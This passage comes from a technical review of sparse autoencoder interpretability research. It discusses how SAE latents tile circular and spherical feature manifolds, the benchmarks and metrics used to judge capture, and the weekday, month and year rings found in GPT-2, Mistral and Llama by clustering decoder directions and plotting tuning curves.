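Extra latents can lower the L1 norm more on a sphere in more dimensions. If an SAE gives each axis two latents, one pointing each way, the average L1 norm of its code is 1.27 on a unit circle and 2.33 on a unit sphere in eight dimensions (author's arithmetic). The lower limit for an exact code is one in both cases. In the experiments, the loss on the higher-dimensional hollow spheres kept falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the measured β was about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions. At that rate, a hundred times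 as many latents reduce the loss by about a fifth.

All the points on a hollow sphere have the same length. Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on points whose length varied between 0.5 and 2, so that the feature had an intensity as well as a value. The loss then stopped falling at about 2q latents, where q is the embedding dimension, which gives four latents for a circle and sixteen for a sphere in eight dimensions. This happened with both ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents stay at zero until their input passes a learned threshold.

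The number 2q probably reflects the code with two opposite latents per axis. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) restates a classical result about sets of vectors whose non-negative combinations reach every point of a q-dimensional space. If removing any vector would break this property, the set has between q + 1 and 2q members, and a set of 2q always consists of opposite pairs.

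Michaud and colleagues call this plateau probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. If the loss on a manifold is flat beyond 2q latents, an extra latent doesn't reduce it, and the total loss is lower if that latent represents a rarer feature. Each manifold then takes a fixed number of latents, however common it is. If every feature filled eight dimensions, an SAE could still find one feature for every sixteen latents, even as the dictionary grew. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity the more realistic case because Engels and colleagues had observed it in real models.

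How widely the argument applies depends on why the plateau occurs, and the encoder seems a likelier cause than the data. If a vector doubles in length, its ideal code doubles too, so tiling helps ideal codes as much as before. Dorrell's proof that each ray gets its own latent doesn't involve length either. A ReLU latent, however, has a fixed threshold, so one that fires within 45 degrees of its own direction at intensity 0.5 fires within 80 degrees at intensity 2. Its receptive field has a constant width only if the threshold is zero, and the field then covers half the circle. Opposite pairs of such latents reconstruct every point exactly at any intensity, but adding more evenly spaced pairs leaves the average L1 norm at 1.27 times the intensity (author's arithmetic), so the extra latents don't help.

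If this explanation is right, the plateau may not occur in TopK SAEs. A TopK encoder without an offset ranks latents by their input, and doubling the vector leaves the ranking unchanged, so receptive fields can be narrow at every intensity. The plateau also seems at odds with SAEs trained on real language models, which do divide temperatures and dates among many latents. This may be because real intensities vary less than fourfold, or because the ripples in real manifolds change the outcome. Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure what effect ripples would have.

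Varying intensity would also make it harder to tell a continuous circle from seven tight clusters. At constant intensity, the loss on the clusters stops falling at seven latents, while adding more latents can still reduce a continuous circle's L1 norm by up to 7 per cent. With intensities from 0.5 to 2, a Monday input at intensity 2 would activate the Tuesday latent more than a Tuesday input at 0.5 would (1.25 against 0.5), so no threshold could separate the two. A ReLU SAE might then use the same four latents for both kinds of data (author's arithmetic). These experiments don't test this, because all their curved shapes are continuously filled.

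### Forty-eight shapes in one space

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark in which several shapes are active at once. It has 48 shapes, six of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred every shape on the origin, scaled it to a root-mean-square length of one and placed it in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data vector is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a very small amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such vectors, using nine values of k from 3 to 25.

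The benchmark is simpler than it looks. The original six circles differ only in radius, so after scaling they differ only in orientation, as do the spheres, disks and segments. All the shapes are equally common, so there is none of the competition between frequent and rare features that the allocation model depends on. The shapes are also not quite in superposition by the researchers' criterion, which requires the embedding dimensions to add up to more than the dimension of the space. Here they add up to 126 (author's arithmetic), so a linear map could in principle separate all 48 shapes.

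### Capture, shattering and dilution defined

Bhalla and colleagues define capture as follows. An SAE captures a manifold of embedding dimension q at precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most q latents such that, for every point x on the manifold,

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where the sum runs over the latents i in S.

When more than q latents share the manifold, the result is called shattering if the sets of latents active at different points barely overlap, and dilution if those sets overlap substantially but no group of q or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold.

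A second version of the definitions uses firing statistics. Each pair of latents in a group scores +1 if the two tend to fire together and −1 if they tend to exclude each other, after adjusting for all the other latents with the Ising model, a statistical model described later. The average score is ρ, and τ is a threshold between zero and one.

| Regime | Size of the group | Average score ρ |
|---|---|---|
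| Capture | About q | τ or more |
| Shattering | Much larger than q | −τ or less |
| Dilution | Much larger than q | Between −τ and τ |

Some groups fit none of these rows, such as the four-latent code on a circle made of two opposite pairs. Of its six possible pairs of latents, the two opposite pairs each contain latents that exclude each other, while the latents in the other four pairs tend to fire together, so ρ is about ⅓ (author's arithmetic). The group is twice the size that capture allows, but hardly "much larger" than q. Yet this is probably the code that the SAEs of Michaud and colleagues learned when intensity varied.

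### The recovery theorem and its assumptions

The previous section described the theorem that guarantees capture by an idealised sparse decoder. It requires q latents that span the manifold's q-dimensional subspace exactly, a reconstruction error of at most λ (here an error, not the weight of a penalty) and decoder directions whose cosine similarities stay within μ of zero, where

μ < 1/(2q − 1)

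The precision of the capture is then of order λ. Here q replaces the previous section's k, because k now means the TopK limit.

The idealised decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the vector, refits the activations of all latents picked so far by least squares, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the vector, and repeats with the remainder. Joel Tropp proved that it picks only latents from the right set when μ is below the limit.

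The proof compares the SAE's code with the exact code that uses only the right q latents. Both codes decode to within λ of the same point, so the difference between them decodes to a vector no longer than λ. If the decoder directions are close enough to perpendicular, this limits the weight that the SAE's code puts outside the right set to at most a constant times λ/(1 − (2q − 1)μ). Dropping the other latents therefore changes the reconstruction by an amount of order λ. The guarantee becomes useless as μ approaches 1/(2q − 1), because the denominator goes to zero.

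The limit on μ is ⅓ for a circle, ⅕ for a sphere and ⅐ for a torus in four dimensions, and it applies to the whole dictionary. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, about 15 pairs would exceed ⅓ (author's arithmetic). If even one feature is finely tiled, the condition also fails for all the others.

A more basic problem is that matching pursuit can give a latent a negative activation, while an SAE with non-negative activations cannot. With two perpendicular latents on a centred circle, the activations that reconstruct the circle exactly are cos θ and sin θ, and each is negative for half the circle. The SAE's two latents can therefore reconstruct exactly only the quarter of the circle between their directions. At the point opposite the middle of that quarter, the SAE's reconstruction is no better than if both latents were inactive.

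The same conflict arises in every dimension above one. If a manifold surrounds the origin, non-negative activations need at least q + 1 directions in its subspace. Any q + 1 unit vectors in q dimensions include a pair with a cosine similarity of at least 1/q in absolute value, which is greater than 1/(2q − 1) (author's arithmetic). An SAE of this kind therefore cannot both meet the theorem's conditions and reconstruct the manifold accurately, unless an offset moves the manifold away from the origin. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) allow negative activations in their dictionaries for a related reason, noting in *Structuring Sparsity* that a non-negative code can reach only a cone within each subspace.

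Every shape in the benchmark is centred on the origin, and the decoder has no offset. The SAEs keep the k largest of 512 activations, which will almost always be positive. The SAEs therefore cannot capture any of the 48 shapes in the strict sense, and the experiment can only measure how close they come.

### How the benchmark measures capture

The main measure, restricted R², is the share of a shape's variance that a few latents explain. Bhalla and colleagues take the vectors in which the shape is active and look at its true contribution to each one. They pick the decoder direction that explains most of the variance in these contributions, remove that direction's share, pick the next best, and continue until they have n latents. They then keep the SAE's activations for those latents, set the rest to zero and decode. If m is the true contribution, m̂ the decoded one and m̄ the average of m,

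R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

The researchers count an R² near one at n = q as compact capture. But with non-negative activations, q latents can explain at most half the variance of a centred segment, three quarters for a circle or disk, and five sixths for an evenly filled sphere (author's arithmetic). A circle needs a third latent before R² can reach one. The researchers also tested n up to q + 2, which allows for the extra latent.

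The way they pick latents causes another problem. Once the procedure removes the variance along one latent's direction, a latent pointing the opposite way explains no additional variance. If two pairs of opposite latents code a circle, the procedure picks one latent from each pair and then has no variance left for choosing a third. R² is only 0.5 at that point, although all four latents together reconstruct the circle perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues use the same measure on SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, where it could make compact codes seem rarer than they are.

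Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10 per cent of a shape's points, after the researchers discard each latent's weakest activations. A latent that responds only to one other shape would fire on about 6 per cent of these points, because each of the other 47 shapes has a 3 in 47 chance of also being present. The threshold excludes such latents, but it also excludes latents that each cover only a small part of the shape. If 24 latents split a circle evenly without overlapping, each fires on about 4 per cent of the points and the support size is zero (author's arithmetic).

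Receptive-field spread measures how far apart the points are on which a typical latent fires. For each latent in the support, the researchers average the distance between pairs of points on which it fires. They then take the median over latents and divide it by the average distance between pairs of points on the whole shape. The result is near zero for a tight patch and one for the entire shape. A latent that fires on half a circle scores 0.73, and the weekday latents from the first section, with receptive fields 103 degrees wide, score 0.45 (author's arithmetic).

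### Three regimes and two candidates for the best sparsity

Restricted R² peaked near k = 4 and fell on both sides. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes as k rises: shattering, capture, then dilution.

The paper gives two accounts of the low-k regime that don't match. The main text and an appendix describe a shattered manifold as having one highly selective latent per region, with the latents mutually exclusive. The captions of the low-k SAE figures instead describe latents that are "broadly shared" across unrelated groups or across manifolds. Both accounts could hold if each latent covers a small patch on several different shapes, but then a latent's firing would no longer indicate which shape is present. Such sharing would also be mostly unnecessary, since 512 latents allow more than ten for each shape.

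Goodfire places the dilution regime between shattering and capture. Its order follows how much different points share the same latents, whereas the benchmark's order follows k. "Intermediate" therefore means dilution in Goodfire's account and capture in the benchmark's.

The peak at k = 4 is also hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. Four shapes are active in every vector, so k = 4 allows one latent per shape. Capturing a circle requires two latents that work together, and using one at a time is the complete shattering described in the previous section. The embedding dimensions average 2.6, so exact codes for four shapes need about 10.5 active latents on average (author's arithmetic). The evidence for a decline below the peak comes from a single setting, k = 3, which has fewer active latents than shapes.

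The best k seems different when judged by the matrix of pairwise couplings between latents, which separates most cleanly into one block per shape when k is between about 8 and 16. That range includes 10.5 and seems a better candidate for the capture regime than k = 4. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result from Chanin, in which decoder directions and latent firing best matched the truth at different values of L0.

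### Later tests with blocks of latents

Two later studies used similar mixtures to test block-sparse featurizers, which are dictionaries that switch small groups of directions on and off together and allow negative activations within a group. Fel and colleagues matched each shape to the block whose firing best predicted its presence. Their three designs explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance, close to a ceiling of 99 per cent, while a TopK SAE explained about 53 per cent.

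Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test with 64 segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, with four of these shapes active at a time. The shapes' embedding dimensions add up to at least 192, more than the 128 available, so the shapes are in superposition. Blocks of three directions reached an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single latents from an SAE of the same size.

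The second figure is about as high as single latents can score. If the shapes are centred on the origin, one non-negative latent can explain at most half the variance of a segment, a quarter for a circle and a sixth for a sphere. An even mix of segments and such curved shapes would therefore score at most 0.33 to 0.38 (author's arithmetic), although shapes stretched along one axis could score higher. Grouping the latents by their firing statistics raised R² to 0.60 with one method and 0.65 with another, so much of the geometry was present in the SAE but spread over several latents.

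They then changed the data so that some features tended to occur together. The two grouping methods' scores dropped to 0.41 and 0.59, while the blocks' score stayed at 0.77. Jerpelea and Ananthram attribute the drop to the methods grouping separate features that fire together. This error confuses a set of related concepts with a tiled variable, and it occurs here in data where the right answer is known.

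Blocks also divide shapes, though less often than ordinary latents do. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. Every shape had a block to itself in at least one dictionary, but many of the curved shapes were split between two blocks in others, so the splits came from training and not from a boundary in the data. The two blocks usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the shape, not separate regions of it. Shapes were still split when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes, and when k was twice the number of active shapes, no shape had a single block to itself. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent on the data with correlated features.

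## Clustering decoder directions: weekdays, months and years

Researchers studying a language model don't know in advance which shapes to look for, as they do when they train SAEs on synthetic shapes, so they need a way to find groups of latents before they know what quantity a group might represent. Engels and colleagues found groups by comparing the latents' decoder directions. This revealed rings of weekdays and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a ring of twentieth-century years in GPT-2.

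### From decoder directions to a plot

The method has five steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Group latents with similar directions into clusters.
3. Run the SAE on many activation vectors. For each vector, set every latent outside one cluster to zero and decode what is left. Skip vectors on which no latent in the cluster fires.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the reconstructions vary most, and plot the points on two of these directions at a time.
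5. Look for shapes by eye, or score each plot for irreducibility.

The third step isolates one possible feature. The activation vector for "Tuesday" in a news report also encodes the topic and the grammar, among other things, and a plot of whole vectors would mix these together. The step also uses how strongly each latent fires. Another researcher later applied PCA to the decoder directions of GPT-2's weekday latents, without the firing strengths, and found the days in the right order but in a much less obvious pattern. He also noticed that these latents tend to fire on several days with different strengths, which suggests that their receptive fields overlap.

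The plots show only what one cluster's latents reconstruct, so an empty stretch of a ring could be a gap in the SAE's reconstruction rather than in the model's activations.

### Scoring irreducibility

To apply their definition of reducibility to real data, Engels and colleagues used two scores for a cloud of points f in a plane. The *separability index* is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where a and b are the coordinates of f after a rotation, and the minimum is over all rotations. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other. If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, S is zero. The researchers tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information on a grid of 40 by 40 cells.

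The *ε-mixture index* is

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

where P is a probability, E is an average over the points, and the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. Each choice of v and c defines a straight line in the plane. The index is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow strip around such a line. The strip's half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line, with ε set to 0.1. A high score means that the feature spends much of its time close to one line, as it would if the plane held separate concepts that never occur together.

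An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. GPT-2's weekday plane had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Among the synthetic features the researchers used to check the tests, a likely mixture had a mixture index of 0.64 and an unlikely one had 0.18.

Neither index reliably distinguishes a continuous circle from seven clumps. An evenly filled circle has a mixture index of about 0.22, while seven equal, tight clumps at the corners of a heptagon have an index of 0.29, because a strip can contain two of them. On the grid that Engels and colleagues used, the separability index is about 2.4 bits for the circle and 2.0 bits for the clumps (author's arithmetic). The real weekday plane looks less irreducible than either ideal shape on both measures, probably because many weak activations are near its centre.

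### The searches in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels and colleagues used an SAE that Joseph Bloom had trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They grouped its latents by spectral clustering and inspected the half of the clusters whose latents were most similar to one another.

For Mistral, they trained their own SAEs on more than a billion tokens. Spectral clustering was hard to run on 65,536 latents, so they built a graph instead. They linked each latent to the two latents with the most similar decoder directions, removed every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster.

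| | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | About 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | About 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Rings found | Weekdays, months, years | Weekdays, months |

The Mistral clusters held between two and 1,000 latents. To test how much the result depended on the settings, the researchers varied the number of neighbours and the threshold, and measured how closely any resulting cluster matched the original weekday cluster. The number of neighbours had little effect. A low threshold merged all the latents into one cluster and a high one left each latent by itself, but the weekday cluster appeared over a range of intermediate thresholds that the researchers consider reasonably stable.

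They also tested whether they could have found GPT-2's rings using the two indices alone, without human inspection. For each of the 1,000 clusters, they averaged both indices over up to four planes, then ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). Weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. When they instead ranked the clusters on each index separately and combined the two ranks, the same three clusters came 8th, 105th and 12th.

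Three clusters picked at random would all land in the top 28 about once in 51,000 tries, and in the top 105 about once in 900 (author's arithmetic). The indices therefore measure some property that these rings have. But the researchers had already found the rings by eye, and eight clusters scored higher than weekdays under the main ranking. The top of that list includes a cluster for the word "such" and one for the letter "B", so a high score does not show that a cluster represents a cyclic quantity.

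Engels and colleagues are unsure why they found so few interpretable shapes. They may have failed to recognise some, the shapes may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked in Gemma 2 2B for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen. Their first search, among SAE decoder directions, found mostly noise. They then searched the model's own activations, where the parallelograms became much clearer once they had removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as one for word length. A high-variance direction of this kind could also hide a ring from someone who looks only at the first few principal components.

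### Could the order be chance?

Seven points around a ring have 6!/2 = 360 possible orders, if we count rotations and mirror images as the same. Weekdays placed at random would therefore have a 1 in 360 chance of falling in calendar order. Twelve points have 11!/2 orders, so the chance for months would be about 1 in 20 million.

The researchers looked at the first four principal components of each GPT-2 cluster, which give six possible planes and so more than one chance to see each pattern. The probability that at least one plane would show the weekdays in order by coincidence is at most one in 60, and for months it is about one in 3.3 million.

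An overly strict test would count all 3,000 or so planes from the 500 inspected clusters, although most clusters contain nothing with a known cyclic order. If every plane held a seven-member cycle, about eight would be in order by luck. If every plane held a twelve-member cycle, the chance of even one being in order by luck would be about one in 6,700 (author's arithmetic). The weekday ring in GPT-2 is therefore modest evidence alone, but the month ring is very unlikely to be an accident, and both rings also appeared in Mistral.

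Seven weekday directions that are mutually perpendicular and equal in length form a regular simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Projecting the simplex onto some plane gives a regular heptagon in calendar order, and other planes give every other order. A ring is therefore informative only if the researchers didn't pick the plane to fit it. PCA meets this condition fairly well, because it ranks directions by variance and does not use the calendar. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly argues that earlier findings of perpendicular directions and polytopes for categories and hierarchies are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

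The ring is also visible without an SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, placed day and month names in sentences and took Mistral's layer-8 activations. After they centred the activations within each sentence, PCA showed a ring for days and a ring for months.

A stricter search would put random groups of latents through the same steps to see how often they produce a convincing shape. Levinson (2026) did this in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* while looking for simplexes in Gemma 2 9B. He divided 16,384 latents into 512 clusters in one run and 768 in another. Thirteen clusters passed his geometric screen, compared with three random groups of matching sizes.

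Levinson then tried to rule out what he calls a "tiling artifact", in which latents span a simplex only because they cover different regions of a shared variable. He tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next token better than the best single latent did. Five of the thirteen clusters passed on at least one set of inputs, and none of the random groups did. But when he pushed the model's activations towards a chosen corner of the simplex, the random groups scored about as well as most of the real clusters.

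Karkada and colleagues proved that separate words can form an ordered ring, so ruling out chance doesn't show that the weekday is a continuous variable.

### Cones, weekends and early mornings

The rings usually appeared on the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, and the ring's radius grew with it. Engels and colleagues therefore describe the whole shape as a cone, whose points have the approximate form

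t · (1, r cos θ, r sin θ)

where t is the intensity, θ is the position in the cycle and r sets the width of the cone. Some of the variation in intensity may come from the SAE, because a ReLU encoder can reconstruct vectors of equal length at different lengths.

The days and months looked mostly discrete along the angle θ. Engels and colleagues note that the days clump at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbouring clumps.

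The Mistral rings also included tokens for "weekend", which lay between Saturday and Sunday, and for seasons, which lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. These positions show that the rings reflect meaning as well as spelling. They are weaker evidence that the rings are continuous, because a word that applies to two discrete days would also land between them if the model added a little of each.

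To look for intermediate values directly, Engels and colleagues wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day. They projected Mistral's layer 30 activations on these phrases onto the plane of the first two principal components of the plain weekday activations. The early version of each day moved towards the day before and the late version towards the day after. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

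Adding a single "early" direction to every day could not do this, because it would move all seven points the same way across the plane. Moving around the circle takes Monday and Thursday in nearly opposite directions, so Mistral must combine the time of day with the particular weekday.

Two explanations remain possible. Mistral may represent the day as a continuous angle, rotated back slightly for "very early on Monday", or it may add some of a discrete "Sunday" concept to "Monday". The first would place the points on the arc between the two days, and the second on the straight line between them. Halfway between neighbouring days, the line is only 10 per cent closer to the centre than the arc (author's arithmetic), which is too small a difference to judge by eye from a plot of fourteen phrases.

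The test also provides little evidence about the latents, because it used layer 30 and the cluster came from layer 8. The weekday latents' tuning curves could still be smooth or abrupt. A later section covers interventions in which Engels and colleagues changed the models' answers by moving activations around the weekday circle.

### What geometry adds to superposition

Superposition explains why a model might store many concepts in nearly perpendicular directions, but it doesn't predict that seven of those directions will form an ordered ring. A debate about this gap began on AI alignment research forums in 2024.

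One researcher imagined describing a layer by listing what each latent means and when it fires, and adding only that the decoder directions are nearly perpendicular. Someone could build a copy from this description with the directions placed at random. The copy would have all the right concepts but would lose the calendar order and anything the model computes from it. The researcher considered this order the interesting finding, and was not very surprised that weekday latents are similar or share a subspace. He concluded that superposition is an incomplete theory, and thought a better one might add to it or replace it.

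One participant replied that the description could include the correlations between latents. A full table of similarities between directions fixes their arrangement, except for a rotation of the whole space. But another participant noted that this concedes the argument, because the table would then contain all the structure that needs explaining.

Others raised the streetlight effect, meaning that researchers may have found circles because circles were the easiest shape to look for. Researchers already knew of circles in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and circles are easy to see in two-dimensional plots. A higher-dimensional shape might go unnoticed or look like a circle in one projection. The counter-argument was that a circle is the natural way to represent addition in a cycle, so circles should appear often whether or not anyone looks for them.

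One of the paper's authors added details about the search. About a dozen GPT-2 clusters seemed to have some structure, including clusters for amounts of money, possibly with separate directions for dollars and cents, and for the dashes in number ranges, ordered by the range's first number. Most of the rest were not obviously interesting, and only weekdays and months stood out among about 2,000 Mistral clusters. He concluded that interesting geometry did not seem to be everywhere in these models, though larger models, larger SAEs or better methods might reveal more.

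The debate also led Engels and colleagues to clarify their terms. They now call their features linear because each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the idea that features are a network's basic units, cited their paper as proof that the one-dimensional model is incomplete, though he allowed that someone might still rescue the model "by adding a lot of epicycles".

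Later work suggests that superposition can still hold without the assumption that directions are placed at random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained autoencoders on ordinary text and found semantic clusters and ordered calendar rings in the weights. The months also formed a ring in a PCA of the data itself. The paper argues that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours solutions that use structure shared by many words.

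### Why cosine clustering worked, and where it should fail

If the decoder directions for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle centred on the origin, adjacent days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart have −0.22, and days three apart have −0.90. A clustering method that required every pair in a cluster to be similar would therefore split the days into separate clusters.

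The graph method puts latents in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them. Monday links to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on round the circle, so all seven weekday latents end up in one cluster even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. Unrelated latents are unlikely to join the chain by accident, because two random directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, far below the threshold of 0.5.

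The cone also helps. If every decoder direction makes an angle α with a shared "weekday" direction, two latents separated by an angle Δ round the ring have a similarity of

cos²α + sin²α cos Δ

When α is 45 degrees, the three similarities rise to 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05. When α is below about 31 degrees, every pair has a similarity above 0.5, and even a method that required every pair to be similar would find the group (author's arithmetic).

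But discrete concepts can share a component too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives the example of a learned direction that mixes "pet" and "cat" equally. If the "dog" latent mixes "pet" and "dog" in the same way, and the three underlying directions are perpendicular, the two latents have a similarity of 0.5. Latents for related breeds or animals could therefore cluster as tightly as latents that each cover part of a circle.

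Cosine clustering should also miss circles that only a few latents represent. When latents are evenly spaced on a plain circle, neighbours exceed the similarity threshold of 0.5 only if there are at least seven latents. Two perpendicular latents have a similarity of zero. When intensity varies, SAEs probably learn two opposite pairs of latents, which have similarities of zero and −1.

Engels and colleagues argue that clusters separated by a similarity threshold span nearly perpendicular subspaces, but this can fail at a threshold of 0.5. For example, four directions in one plane, at 0, 50, 120 and 170 degrees, form two clusters, the first two and the last two, because no similarity between the clusters exceeds 0.35. Yet each cluster spans the whole plane (author's arithmetic). A circle with uneven coverage could therefore appear as two unrelated features. Levinson's method avoids this problem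 by grouping directions that share a low-dimensional subspace, whatever the angles between them.

Near-duplicate latents can split a group when each latent links to only two neighbours. If each weekday had three almost identical latents, each latent would link only to the other two for its day, and the week would split into seven clusters.

A correct cluster may contain only part of the representation. In an SAE for Mistral's layer 8, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28 per cent of the 77 latents' total activation on those names. Some of the others may encode grammar or spelling, but a plot made from only the 12 can't show what the others contribute to the representation of months.

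### How close decoder directions come

The similarity between nearest neighbours also gives a rough test for very fine tiling. If an SAE used many latents to tile one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions would be close together. On a plain circle, neighbours have a similarity above 0.97 when there are at least 26 latents (author's arithmetic).

Michaud and colleagues looked for such crowding in Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearest neighbours were much more similar than random directions, but few latents had an almost identical neighbour. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a nearest neighbour with a similarity above 0.97.

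Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one SAE with about 262,000 latents. In every case, the nearest neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens, so the pair could not be tiling anything. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or single letters. The researchers have no explanation, but wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training and then lost one of two latents that had moved too close together, because losing it reduced L0.

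The result is evidence against dozens of latents crowding onto single circles in these SAEs. It doesn't rule out rings of seven latents, which have much lower similarities, or crowding on manifolds with many dimensions. Even 10,000 latents spread evenly over a sphere in eight-dimensional space would have nearest-neighbour similarities of only about 0.8 (author's arithmetic).

Michaud and colleagues got a different result from an SAE with 7,680 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on one layer of InceptionV1. A meaningful fraction of its latents had a nearly identical neighbour. This could be fine tiling, but they point out that it could also be duplication, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. Two copies of a latent can split its activation without changing the reconstruction or the sum of the activations. An L0 penalty counts the second copy as another active latent, which may be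 why live duplicates were rare in Gemma Scope.

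## Latent activity plotted against a known value

Researchers can start from a known quantity instead of clustering decoder directions. They write a prompt with a blank, such as "They are … years old.", fill the blank with each value in a range, run the model on each prompt, and record every latent's activation at a chosen token. The resulting tuning curves show which values activate each latent, whether neighbouring receptive fields overlap, and whether the group covers the whole range.

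### What a tuning curve can show

In a ReLU SAE, a latent has the activation ReLU(w · x + c), where x is the activation vector, w is the latent's row of encoder weights, and c is its offset. As the value changes, x moves along the manifold and w · x traces the manifold's projection onto a line. The tuning curve is the part of that projection above −c, so its shape depends on the manifold's shape.

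If the manifold is straight, its projection onto a latent's direction rises or falls steadily, and every latent that responds to the value fires hardest at one end of the range. Two latents pointing in opposite directions can represent the whole range. A circle gives a sine wave with one peak per turn, and a helix can give a peak on every turn. A rounded bump in the middle of an open range therefore means the manifold bends. In a TopK SAE, a latent is also set to zero when enough other latents have larger activations, so even a straight manifold can produce a limited receptive field, but the tuning curve would be a ramp with a sudden edge.

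The researcher chooses the variable, so a latent that seems tuned to it may be tuned to another variable that correlates with it. For example, if a sentence enters the model alone, its length in tokens is also the position of its last token, so a latent that seems tuned to sentence length may be tuned to token position. Most templates also use names or whole numbers, which leaves the values in between untested. A tuning curve shows only what a latent's activity correlates with, which may not be what later layers use.

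The template can change the shape of the manifold. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models short texts with a date for each of three people, followed by an unfinished sentence to complete with one of the names. For each candidate shape, they fitted a linear projection of the activations so that distances between points matched those expected for that shape, then scored the fit on held-out prompts. A circle fitted the dates best when the model had to name the person who came first. Separate clusters fitted best when it had to name the person born in a particular season.

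These models read from left to right, so the difference can arise only when the model reaches the question, which follows the date. Tuning curves recorded from that point on might be smooth bumps for one question and flat steps for the other, even with the same dates in the prompt. Tiblias and colleagues compared shapes but did not plot latents, and they caution that competing shapes often score similarly.

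### Six quantities in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues ran the broadest study of latent activity against known values. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their datasets include the six below.

| Quantity | Inputs | Shape | Latent activity shown by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 199, "The date is …" | Helix | Tuning curves of ten latents per SAE |
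| Days | 420, "It's … on …" | Circle | Map of the most active latent |
| Colours | About 900, "The hex code … is for the color" | Paraboloid (a bowl) | Tuning curves over hue |
| Temperature | 150, "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | Line | Two latents, at opposite ends |
| Age | 99, "They are … years old." | Line | None |
| Sentence length | 5,000 Wikipedia sentences | Line | Tuning curves |

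Hue runs around the colour surface, and lightness is another dimension. The researchers also found that places form a tree-like arrangement, while formality and political bias form lines.

The choice of token affects how to interpret the results. In the temperature template, the last token is "outside", so the model must have carried the temperature forward from an earlier token. A latent that tracks temperature there can't just be responding to the number's token. The year and day templates are a weaker test because their last token is part of the value itself.

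The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs are described earlier. The fourth, BatchTopK, limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. The fifth, Matryoshka, learns nested dictionaries, in which a small group of latents must reconstruct the activations before larger groups refine the result. The main analysis uses only SAEs that explain more than 85 per cent of the variance, which 16 of the 25 listed SAEs do (author's count).

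### How many latents each manifold takes

Bhalla and colleagues tested for capture using the restricted R² from their synthetic benchmark. The variance explained, averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, kept rising until the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension, then levelled off. They conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime.

The levelling-off point probably overstates how many latents a manifold needs. In the benchmark, the researchers knew each shape's exact contribution to every vector. Nobody knows this for Llama, so the target is presumably the full activations, which also contain other differences between prompts. The Wikipedia sentences differ in topic and grammar as well as length, and explaining the variance from topic and grammar would take many latents even if two were enough for length. An average over all the datasets can't show whether the SAEs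 captured any single manifold compactly.

Some of the redundancy may come from incomplete training. With 64 latents active, the TopK SAE with 32,768 latents explained 85.2 per cent of the variance, while the one with 65,536 explained 84.5 per cent. The wider SAE could have matched the narrower one by learning the same latents and leaving the rest unused, so its lower score suggests that training stopped too early.

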